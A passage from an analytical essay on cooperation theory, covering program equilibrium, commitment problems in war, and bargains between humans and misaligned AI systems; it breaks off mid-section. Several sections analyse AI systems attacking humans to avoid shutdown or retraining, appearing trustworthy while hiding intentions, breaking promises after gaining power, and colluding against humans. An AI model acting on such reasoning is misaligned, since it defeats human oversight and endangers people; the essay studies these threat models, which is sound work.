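r ≥ (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)].

The threshold is 5/7, or about 71%, in the greed-led example, 80% in the fear-led one, and 75% with Yudkowsky's payoffs. Since T − S is the sum of greed, fear and R − P, greed and fear affect the threshold only through their total.

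A player who expects defection may think that r differs between its two moves. Suppose it believes that the rival reasons as it does with probability m and otherwise defects regardless. Defecting then yields P, and cooperating yields mR + (1 − m)S. Cooperating is better when m exceeds (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 in the greed-led example and 2/3 in the fear-led one. In the greed-led example, an evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate even if it thinks the rival is 60% likely to be a committed defector and only 40% likely to reason as it does.

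If the rival would otherwise cooperate unconditionally, m must be at least 1/2 in both examples, because defecting could then exploit the rival. Suspecting that a rival would otherwise defect can therefore make cooperating easier to justify, but only when greed is the larger obstacle.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning however high r is. They hold that a player should consider only what its choice would cause, and in a single round its choice cannot affect the other player's.

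The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dispute over cooperating with a similar agent is the older dispute over Newcomb's problem in another form. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box, and also gets whatever is in an opaque one. A predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box only if it predicts that the person will leave the thousand. Lewis replaces the predictor with a second prisoner. Each prisoner is offered $1,000, and each gets $1 million only if the other declines theirs. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner should decline once r, the probability that both prisoners choose alike, exceeds 50.05%. Evidential and causal decision theory therefore disagree even when the prisoners are only slightly alike.

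Lewis would take the thousand however alike the prisoners were. He would get the million or not regardless of what he did, so taking the thousand always leaves him $1,000 better off. (Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, discusses an objection that the two problems differ in what the chooser knows.)

Hofstadter replies by imagining the other players' answers already sealed in envelopes on the table. A player who reconsiders and switches from defecting to cooperating doesn't change their contents. But he has learned where good reasoning leads, so he has reason to revise his guess about what the others wrote. A causal theorist can accept this but still object that getting good news about the others is different from making them cooperate. Leslie (1991) argues that the difference doesn't matter in practice, because a reliable link of this kind, which he calls quasi-causation,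 is as good as true causation for getting things done.

Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, takes a middle position. His agent regards itself as a computation that may be running in more than one place, and chooses as if it were deciding the result everywhere that computation runs. It therefore cooperates with a player who runs the same computation. But it does not respond to every correlation. If an act is only a symptom of a trait that causes harm in some other way, avoiding the act does not prevent the harm, and Yudkowsky's theory agrees with causal decision theory. Spohn instead justifies cooperation by changing what counts as a solution of the game, allowing equilibria in which the players' moves depend on each other.

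The two sides agree about the payoffs. At r = 0.9 in the greed-led example, players who cooperate average 2.7 and players who defect average 1.4, but each cooperator would have got more by defecting if the other's move had stayed the same. The two sides disagree about which of these facts should guide the choice, and no experiment can settle that. For most pairs of strangers the disagreement doesn't matter, because both theories recommend defecting when r is below 5/7, and Lewis points out that another person is probably not a very exact replica of oneself.

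### Choosing what kind of player to be

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition a self-interested person should choose before meeting anyone. A straightforward maximizer defects in every dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it believes are also constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier thought people were "translucent" to each other, meaning that they could judge each other's dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty.

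Let f be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them. Being a constrained maximizer pays when

p/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − f)/f] × (P − S)/(R − P).

| Share of constrained maximizers | p/e needed, greed-led example | p/e needed, fear-led example |
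|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 20 |

A person who expects most others to defect can therefore still do well by being disposed to cooperate conditionally, but has to be much better at recognising the people who will cooperate.

Critics reply that a disposition may be worth having without being worth acting on. Once one person has judged another trustworthy and cooperated, the other still gains more by defecting. Gauthier's argument requires people who cannot, or will not, reconsider at that moment.

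### Programs that read each other

A player that sends a computer program to choose for it has no such moment of temptation, because the code already settles what the program will do. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) imagine two charitable funds, each with a last $10,000 to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each also values street cleaning in its own town at 3 units per dollar, but places no value on street cleaning in the other's town. In thousands of units, each fund gets 40 (R) if both give to climate work and 30 (P) if both give to street cleaning. If they choose differently, the one that gives to street cleaning gets 50 (T) and the other gets 20 (S). The funds are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma even though they share a goal.

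Suppose each fund submits a program that can read the other program's source code before choosing. This creates a new game in which the funds' moves are programs. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium of this new game a program equilibrium. The simplest cooperative one uses CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both funds submit CliqueBot, both cooperate, and if one fund switched to any other program, the other fund's CliqueBot would defect.

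Causal decision theorists have no objection to this, because the choice of program really does affect what the other program does. But CliqueBot rejects any program that differs from it by a single character. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two researchers invented it independently, one as a BASIC program and the other as a mathematical formula. Their versions would have defected against each other.

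### Why two FairBots cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that respond to what the other program's code does rather than how it is written. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot.

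Löb's theorem, a result in logic, rules out mutual defection when two FairBots meet, even though it seems as consistent as mutual cooperation because each bot's choice depends on the other's. According to the theorem, arithmetic can prove any statement for which it can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true".

Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same holds with the two reversed. Both facts follow from reading the code.
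2. A proof of C contains a proof that each of them cooperates.
3. So if C has a proof, both cooperate, which makes C true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3, because it follows from the two programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove C. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The theorem depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L has a proof, then C is true". Suppose L has a proof. Arithmetic can then prove that L has a proof, and combining this fact with L gives a proof of C. By step 3, C is then true. This argument shows that if L has a proof, then C is true, which is what L means. The argument is therefore a proof of L, so C is true.

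Two FairBots cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages. A version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length also works if the limit is high enough.

A small change to what the program must prove reverses the result. Suppose each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though each looks more trusting than FairBot. All five steps go through with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each program proves that the other will defect.

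### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so passes up the chance to exploit it. Barasz and colleagues count this as a mistake. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The second condition rules out programs that would cooperate with anyone.

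PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger set of axioms for the second test. FairBot defects on DefectBot because no proof exists that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that none exists requires assuming that the axioms of arithmetic don't lead to a contradiction, which those axioms cannot prove.

The table gives the row program's payoff in the greed-led example.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
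|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column. But no program does best against all possible opponents, because someone can always write one that punishes whatever PrudentBot does. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

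PrudentBot behaves as an unsafe power, as defined earlier. It exploits a cooperator whenever it can, but cooperates reliably with any program whose cooperation it can show is conditional. Barasz and colleagues defend the exploitation with the example of a person with a cold, who owes the virus nothing for not mutating into something worse. They add that someone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would have different payoffs and would not be in a prisoner's dilemma. A safe power therefore does not need PrudentBot's second test.

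Such programs remove the risk of trusting for a player who expects defection. FairBot and PrudentBot both get P against an unconditional defector, never S. Their designers don't need an optimistic estimate of q, because whether the programs cooperate depends on how the other program decides. But they also defect against a program whose code is too obscure for anyone to prove what it will do, even if it would have cooperated.

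### Simulation and imperfect reading

Proofs about real software can take impractically long to find. A simpler method is to simulate the other program, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a program that avoids this. With a small probability, such as 1%, it cooperates without simulating anything, and otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. If both players submit this program, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and each program above it copies that result, so both players cooperate. At 1%, the chain is 100 simulations long on average.

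The probability of cooperating outright has to stay low enough that an opponent can't gain by exploiting it. The upper limits are 1/3 in the greed-led example and 1/2 in the fear-led one. These match the limits on forgiveness in generous tit for tat between patient players, because the simulation takes the place of the previous round. The simulation is also a weak point, since a program that could tell it from the real game would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

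Reading may also be unreliable. Suppose a reader correctly predicts a program's move with probability r and copies the predicted move. On average, the program's designer gets rR + (1 − r)S from a program that cooperates and rP + (1 − r)T from one that defects. These formulas are the same as the evidential reasoner's, so the thresholds are still 71% and 80%. Here a causal theorist has to accept them too, because the designer's choice of program affects the prediction.

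Agents may not need full access to each other's code to cooperate. In *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let each player see only a single number measuring how similar they are. They prove that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, and find that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate using this number. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. The option to simulate can benefit both players if distrust of the simulated player is all that prevents cooperation, but it leaves both worse off in some other games.

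Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that AI systems are more likely than people to meet near-copies of themselves, since software is easy to copy and developers may train several systems in the same way. They also say that program equilibrium assumes designers choose their programs well, and leaves open the hard question of how an agent could learn to reason like this by itself. Barasz and colleagues do not think their theorems apply straightforwardly to people, companies or governments. Their methods also don't help two players choose between several cooperative outcomes when each prefers a different one.

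### Why this does not make the strong generous

The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that reasoning in this way would not make a powerful agent kind to weaker ones. Such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would do the same thing whatever the agent did.

Soares imagines people who have a paperclip maximizer locked in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. They cannot fully understand its code, but it looks trustworthy, and they decide to take a 50% chance of half the universe. Let h be the chance that they release a maximizer that would keep the bargain, and b the chance that they release an otherwise identical one that would break it. On average, the first kind gets h/2 of the universe and the second gets b. Keeping the bargain is therefore worthwhile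 only if h is at least twice b. People who rely on a general impression would release both kinds equally often, so the maximizer loses nothing by breaking its word.

People's decision has to depend on what this particular agent would do later, so being better than chance at telling good agents from bad ones in general is not enough. The agent has a reason to make itself readable, but a stronger reason to appear readable while hiding its intentions.

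Soares allows one exception. Suppose a tenth of the players an agent will meet are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. In the greed-led example, an agent that cooperates with rocks averages 3, and one that exploits them averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. The weak are then safe because other players are watching how the strong treat the weak. Soares doubts that enough of these observers exist, or that they could offer a powerful agent as much as it would gain by taking everything.

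He also doubts that the bargain would be much use to people who could enforce it. Even if humans could read an AI closely enough to verify that it would honour a complicated bargain, they could more easily build one that would help them without a bargain.

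## Can a bargain hold when the unsafe side may become the stronger

The paperclip maximizer in Soares's box can promise half the universe because nobody can make it keep the promise once it is out. Political scientists have met the same difficulty in explaining wars. A war destroys things that both sides want, so some division of the disputed goods would almost always leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which an agreement fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

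In Fearon's account of this problem, states understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. Costly signals and inspections of intent cannot help them, since neither side is unsure what the other wants.

### A war that a small promise would prevent

Suppose two sides divide a pie of size 1 in each of two periods. Either can start a war instead, and the winner takes everything from then on, but the fighting destroys 20% of it. One side is in decline and would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period and 0.3 in the second.

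If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28. If it waits, it will be weak when the two sides divide the second pie. War would then bring it only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the rising side need not offer more. Even if the rising side gives it all of today's pie as compensation, the declining side ends up with 1.24, less than it expects from fighting now, so it should attack.

If the rising side could bind itself to leave just 0.04 more of the second pie, 0.28 instead of 0.24, the declining side would have no reason to fight. The rising side would gladly do so, because it would keep 0.72, and a war now gives it only 0.32. But both sides know that it will be able to take back the extra 0.04 in the second period. Caring somewhat about the other side isn't enough to prevent this, because the rising side gains exactly what the other loses and will take the 0.04 back if its overlap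 weight α is below 1. The declining side is safe only if the rising side values the other's share as highly as its own or cares about keeping its word.

More destructive wars are easier to avoid. Let p₁ and p₂ be the declining side's chances of winning now and later, and let d be the share that war destroys. The declining side should attack when

(2p₁ − p₂)(1 − d) > 1.

In the example, this holds until d reaches about 23%. At 25%, fighting is worth 1.2 and waiting is worth up to 1.225, so the two sides can find a peaceful division.

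These figures assume that the stronger side keeps everything peace saves in the second period. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this happens when one side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the declining side could keep more than a fifth of the saving, it would do better to wait even when war destroys only 20%.

### Why speed matters

Fearon describes three kinds of commitment problem, and Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind all of them. If the periods continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of δ, the winner of a war takes every later pie, less the share destroyed. Speed matters because a side with an 80% chance of winning today can tolerate only a limited fall in that chance before the next period.

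| Discount factor (δ) | Largest tolerable fall, 20% destroyed | Largest tolerable fall, 50% destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 points | Any |
| 0.9 | 5 points | 13 points |
| 0.99 | 0.45 points | 1.2 points |

With a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and a war that destroys 20% of what is at stake, war breaks out if the declining side's chance of winning falls from 80% to 30% in one period, or even in five equal steps. If the fall takes twelve equal steps, the rising side can compensate the other enough at each step to avoid war. Patience sustained cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes war more likely, because a patient player gives more weight to its future weakness.

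A first-strike advantage is a shift in power that happens as soon as one side attacks. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that a state wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if its rival does, and that each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. The state then needs a share of at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking, but its rival will refrain only if that share is at most 0.5, so no division satisfies both. Fearon points out that repeated interaction cannot keep the gunslingers at peace, however long the future, because the one who is shot dead cannot retaliate.

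The third kind arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power, so conceding it makes the other side stronger and more likely to demand more. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967.

Better information can even hasten a war of this sort. Powell notes that in the 1930s Britain grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, and therefore more certain that it could not accept his aims. He adds that a state may also fight because maintaining the forces that deter a rival indefinitely would cost more than a war to remove the threat.

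### Humans and misaligned AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask whether law could keep the peace between humans and AI systems that pursue goals humans do not share. They focus on moderately powerful systems, which humans cannot reliably control but which could not defeat humans without risk.

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would back a decision to shut the first one down. A system able to plan can foresee this and has a reason to act before it happens. Threats of punishment don't give it any more reason to hold back, because it already expects to be shut down.

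Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AI systems as another, and each can attack or ignore the other. Human attacks include shutting an AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side would aim to disable the other permanently, since a lesser attack invites a counterattack. In this table and the later ones, the AI systems' payoff comes first.

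| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1000 / 1000 | 5000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5000 | 3000 / 3000 |

The numbers rest on four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains resources that the other side would have used.
- Attacking destroys some of what there is to win, and the attacker may lose.
- Offence has the advantage, so it is better to attack than to have to defend.
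- Two attacks destroy more than one.

The resulting payoffs are a thousand times those in the greed-led prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein say that an assurance game or chicken could also describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of the three to escape. The choice matters because an overlap weight of one half turns the greed-led example into chicken.

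### Why protection from harm is not enough

Legal protection from deletion or forced changes to their goals might make AI systems less dangerous. Salib and Goldstein model this protection as a payoff transfer of 1500 from humans to AI systems when the systems obey and humans exploit their work.

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1000 / 1000 | 5000 / 0 |
| AI systems obey | 1500 / 3500 | 3000 / 3000 |

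The systems now do better to obey when humans exploit them, and as long as they obey, humans do better to keep exploiting them. The resulting peace depends on this exploitation, because the systems would gain by attacking if humans stopped.

This peace is also fragile. The transfer must be larger than 1000, or the AI systems will attack, but it must leave humans with more than 3000, or they will prefer to ignore the systems. In the terms used so far, it must exceed the AI systems' fear (P − S) and stay below the humans' greed (T − R). Protection from harm can therefore keep this kind of peace only when greed is larger than fear. If an unopposed attack is worth 3999 instead of 5000, greed is 999 and fear is 1000, so no transfer can produce this peace.

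Salib and Goldstein also object that AI systems would not trust the protection. Everything it gives them comes from humans, who would be tempted to withdraw it when it became a burden. If humans expected the systems to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to attack while they still could. Once the systems anticipated this, both sides would be back in the original dilemma.

### What contracts change

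Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage done to them. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to spend on its own goals. Without courts, such a deal is a small prisoner's dilemma, but a court can change the incentives by making whichever side cheats pay damages.

| | Without courts | With courts |
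|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 3 each | 3 each |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Neither delivers | 1 each | 1 each |

When courts enforce contracts, each party does better by delivering what it promised, whatever the other party does. Property rights and the right to sue make those contracts worth having. Without property rights, anyone could seize what an AI system earned, and without the right to sue, an offer of work could amount to a threat.

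A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many exchanges, each small enough for a court to handle. The prospect of future exchanges gives both sides a reason not to attack. If each exchange is worth 3 and a successful attack is worth 5000, 1667 exchanges are worth more than the attack.

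| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1000 / 1000 | 5000 / 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0 / 5000 | More than 5000 each |

Trade makes peace possible, but mutual attack is still an equilibrium because this is an assurance game. If trade is worth V in total, trading is the better choice when the chance that the other side will also trade is at least 1000/(V − 4000).

| Total value of trade (V) | Chance of the other side's trading needed |
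|---|---|
| 5001 | 99.9% |
| 6000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 2% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that rational players would choose trade because it pays so much more than conflict. They also argue that trade is risk-dominant, but this holds only once trade is worth more than 6000, which takes 2000 exchanges. They accept that when the payoffs are closer, or either side doubts the other's rationality, the players need something else to coordinate on, and they suggest that the law could serve.

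### How long the future has to be

The model makes trade look safer than it is because it leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But with a discount factor of δ per exchange, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. If the two sides trade once a day, they must value a payoff a year away at at least about 80% of the same payoff today. That may be reasonable for a patient system in a stable world, but much less so if either side thinks the relationship has a one-in-four chance of ending within the year.

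The model also treats the payoff of an attack as the attacker's total for the whole game, no matter when the attack comes. A side that attacks after a thousand profitable exchanges gets 5000 altogether, as if it had lost its earlier earnings. This assumption is why cooperation survives a game of only three rounds in Salib and Goldstein's appendix. If attackers kept what they had already earned, each side would compare an attack with future trade alone, and would attack in the last round. Elsewhere, Salib and Goldstein say that peace requires a game with no fixed end. If earnings are kept, the number of past exchanges matters much less than it does in the model, with its figure of 1667. Future trade has to be worth more than an attack at every point, including after one side has grown stronger.

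They argue that a bargain could hold for a long time, even if AI systems became better than people at every task. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. She still does better to pay an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, a system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for something it valued more.

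The bargain works only if the system lacks a resource that people don't need. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a system short of energy would be better off taking the power supply and letting humans starve. An AI system could also, they acknowledge, become so powerful that it would lose nothing by attacking and gain nothing from trade. They say people would die whether or not such a system had rights.

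There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the idea that commerce gives people a stake in peace, but they provide little evidence about a partner whose power is growing faster than anyone can respond.

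### A promise to be kept later

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a bargain in which an AI system has to keep its side only after it has become more powerful than the people it bargained with. When the bargain is proposed, the system is young and indifferent to human wishes, and people can still shut it down. They would let it grow into a superintelligence in return for a promise to use a good part of the universe's resources on a future that people would like. The supplement argues that people should refuse the bargain because the system would not keep its promise.

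One reason is that the system probably won't care about promises for their own sake. Humans often keep their word even when cheating would benefit them, which the supplement explains as a shortcut of natural selection. A reputation for honesty was useful among people who dealt with each other repeatedly, and a general distaste for cheating could evolve more easily than the ability to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them. Training an AI system is a different process and would be unlikely to produce the same shortcut.

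The other reason is that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Even if some systems could bind their future selves, people could not tell which ones, as with Soares's boxed maximizer. The supplement compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The buyer should accept only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. But a dealer who sees that the buyer cannot judge cars will bring out a broken one, no matter how many good ones he has.

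People would have to predict how the system would reason once it was far more capable, which is harder than finding out whether it means its promise now. The supplement suggests thinking of the later system as a different person, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. According to the supplement, two superintelligences might make binding deals by reading each other's minds, as FairBot does with code, or by jointly building a third one that both trusted and gradually handing it power. But humans could do neither, because they couldn't check what they were reading or building.

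As a historical parallel, the supplement cites the European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. It adds that Europeans kept some of the treaties, and that some rulers have generously rewarded foreign backers they no longer needed. These cases show that a stronger party may break its word, but not how often. The argument about AI systems therefore has to rest on how their motives differ from human ones, which is still a prediction.

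### Where the two arguments meet

Salib and Goldstein rely on contracts that fall due soon, while courts can still enforce them, rather than on a promise of this kind. They agree with the supplement that nothing would bind an AI system that had become powerful enough, but disagree with it about the period before that, when a moderately powerful system might be gaining power.

In that period humans are the declining side of the two-period example. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids the trap because it gives both sides more to share. Suppose peaceful trade enlarges both pies by the same percentage, while a war now would be fought over the original pies. If humans have a 0.8 chance of winning now and a 0.3 chance later, and war destroys a fifth of the pies, trade needs to add only about 3% to make waiting worth as much to humans as the 1.28 they expect from fighting now. This strongly supports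 Salib and Goldstein's view, as long as the shift leaves humans with some power.

If humans will have no chance of winning in the second period, the rising side can leave them nothing then, so all their compensation must come from today's pie. Trade then has to add 28%. Without trade, humans would do better to attack now if their chance of winning was above 62.5%, and otherwise to take what they could get today. This understates the danger because it treats losing the second pie as an ordinary loss. If losing it means extinction, people may refuse any advance payment.

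Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make matters worse if an AI system used its earnings to become so powerful that humans could no longer win a conflict they might have won earlier. They propose attaching duties to the rights. For example, a system could lose its right to trade if it improved its own abilities without human oversight. They also would not grant it rights to improve itself, copy itself freely or keep its activities private. Such duties work only while the penalties matter to the system and humans can tell when it breaks a duty.

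### Making human promises believable

An AI system considering a deal also has to trust the humans, whose promises are the doubtful ones before the shift in power. People can delete the system or not pay it. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems offer a partial solution, because a company that breaks a contract today still has to answer to a court it doesn't control. The system would need fair access to that court as well as the right to sue.

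Salib and Goldstein also recommend granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak. At that stage people could make the systems work for nothing, so sharing the proceeds with them would be a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein answer the worry that early rights would be impossible to withdraw by arguing that humans would readily override them if AI systems did something frightening. But the easier the rights are to withdraw, the less assurance they give. A grant that humans could cancel only after a court had found a serious violation would be more convincing than one they could cancel whenever they became afraid.

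*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* rejects deals with a future superintelligence but says that people should keep any promise they do make to an AI system. In mid-2024, some users offered ChatGPT $2000 for a better answer, with no intention of paying. This sometimes worked. The supplement condemns the practice, even though it says ChatGPT is probably not conscious, because it holds that people owe fair dealing to anything that can make an agreement. Also, if AI systems learn that such offers are usually false, they have good reason to disbelieve a sincere one.

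### Goldstein on war between humans and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is less hopeful than in the article he wrote with Salib. Like Fearon, he starts from the observation that most conflicts do not end in war because war is wasteful. If each side has an even chance of winning and fighting destroys 20% of the resources, any division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both. He then argues that the common reasons such bargains fail would be unusually strong between humans and AI systems.

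The two sides might disagree about who would win a war. If humans put their chance at 80% and AI systems put theirs at 60%, humans would demand at least 64% of the resources and AI systems at least 48%, which adds up to more than there is. Goldstein expects such disagreements because there has never been a war of this kind, test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent. Better measurement of AI abilities could reduce the problem, since it is one of information.

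Better measurement would not solve the commitment problem. Within that problem, Goldstein worries most about sudden shifts in power. He notes that Fearon later found that rational states can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. But the abilities of AI systems grow with computing power and data, sometimes in jumps, and could grow faster if the systems improved themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same concern to states when one of them may be about to build a superintelligence.

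Some of the things that humans and AI systems would want to bargain over are themselves sources of power, such as a system's freedom to improve itself or the humans' ability to switch it off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even limited improvement shifts some power. But in the table of tolerable falls, with δ = 0.9 and 20% destroyed, the stronger side can accept a loss of five points in a period, so a slow enough rate of improvement could be a compromise. The harder part is making sure the system keeps to that rate.

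Goldstein also fears that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. He models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies have settled on limits without negotiating them, such as stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, so the two sides would have fewer such limits to recognise.

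His proposals include capping improvements in AI abilities, giving AI systems territory, and letting them take part in democratic politics. In their joint article, Salib and Goldstein make no firm prediction about political rights. They point out that foreign companies keep their contracts and property in countries where they cannot vote, because governments would lose valuable trade if they seized everything the companies own.

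### What would make each side right

The case for a bargain is strongest if AI systems gain power gradually, because each side can then adjust the terms and no single payment has to make up for a large future loss. If an AI system could go from moderate to overwhelming power within a few months, humans would have little time to notice, and a contract that depended on years of later trade would give the system no reason to wait. Salib and Goldstein expect moderately powerful systems to dominate in the short and medium term, but Goldstein's own account of sudden jumps in ability gives reasons to doubt this.

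For trade to keep the peace, its gains have to last. A vaccine delivered this year is a real gain, but it does not restrain a system that will need nothing from people next year. The system has a reason to keep trading if it can still earn more from humans than it could take from them, after subtracting the damage a war would do. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep that damage high, for instance by preparing to cripple advanced chip production if attacked. In the two-period example, raising the share destroyed from 20% to 25% was enough to make peace possible. The threat of such damage would not deter a system that could first disable the means of carrying it out.

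An outside enforcer could close the gap of 0.04 in that example with a penalty slightly larger than the gap. Ordinary courts can impose such a penalty as long as both sides need them or neither can overthrow them. Salib and Goldstein's model treats all AI systems as one player, so it doesn't cover cases where several systems depend on the courts and would resist an AI that attacked. Those systems might protect the humans' contracts to protect their own. They might also agree among themselves to divide what the humans have.

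Without such an enforcer, a bargain depends on what humans can verify. They can check whether a vaccine works before they pay for it, and a system that wants the next contract has a reason to deliver. Humans can make that kind of deal without knowing what the system will want in ten years. They would need to know this to rely on its promise to share the universe. If they cannot tell which systems would keep that promise, they should give it no weight when deciding whether to let a system become more powerful.

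## Which game the rivals in AI development are playing

Salib and Goldstein modelled humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma partly because that game is the hardest to escape. People also disagree about which game the companies and governments building those systems are playing with one another. All of them want to avoid a catastrophe, but each wants to be ahead and suspects the others of skipping precautions to get there. Cooperating here means developing AI carefully, even if that is slower, and defecting means cutting corners for speed.

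### The case for each game

The argument that AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma rests partly on how much the winner would gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons. If he is right, a state has reason to hurry whatever its rival does, because hurrying lets it win if the rival is careful and avoid defeat if the rival hurries too. Haste also harms people who didn't choose it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, observe that whoever deploys a new technology often keeps the benefits while the risks spread widely. For example, if criminals use a company's model to rob banks, the company pays for little of the damage.

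Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the argument about the prize but draw the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly want to survive. A rival that learned of a project to build superintelligence might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the builders lost control of a system that could defeat the world's armies, it could destroy their own state as well. If they kept control, a handful of people would have the means to overthrow their government. A state that wanted above all to survive would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected others to. That makes the race an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

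Their third danger, a coup, is a weaker deterrent than the other two. It threatens a country's citizens, but it may not deter the leader who would carry it out.

Others have since also interpreted the rivalry as an assurance game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

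### Where one game turns into the other

Much of the dispute is about how often a reckless win would end in catastrophe, and how bad that would be for the winner. In the greed-led example, suppose a reckless winner causes a catastrophe with probability p. Both sides get −5 if there is a catastrophe, and otherwise the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. There is no such risk if both developers are careful. If both are reckless, the risk is still p, because one of them wins. A player's average payoffs are then as follows.

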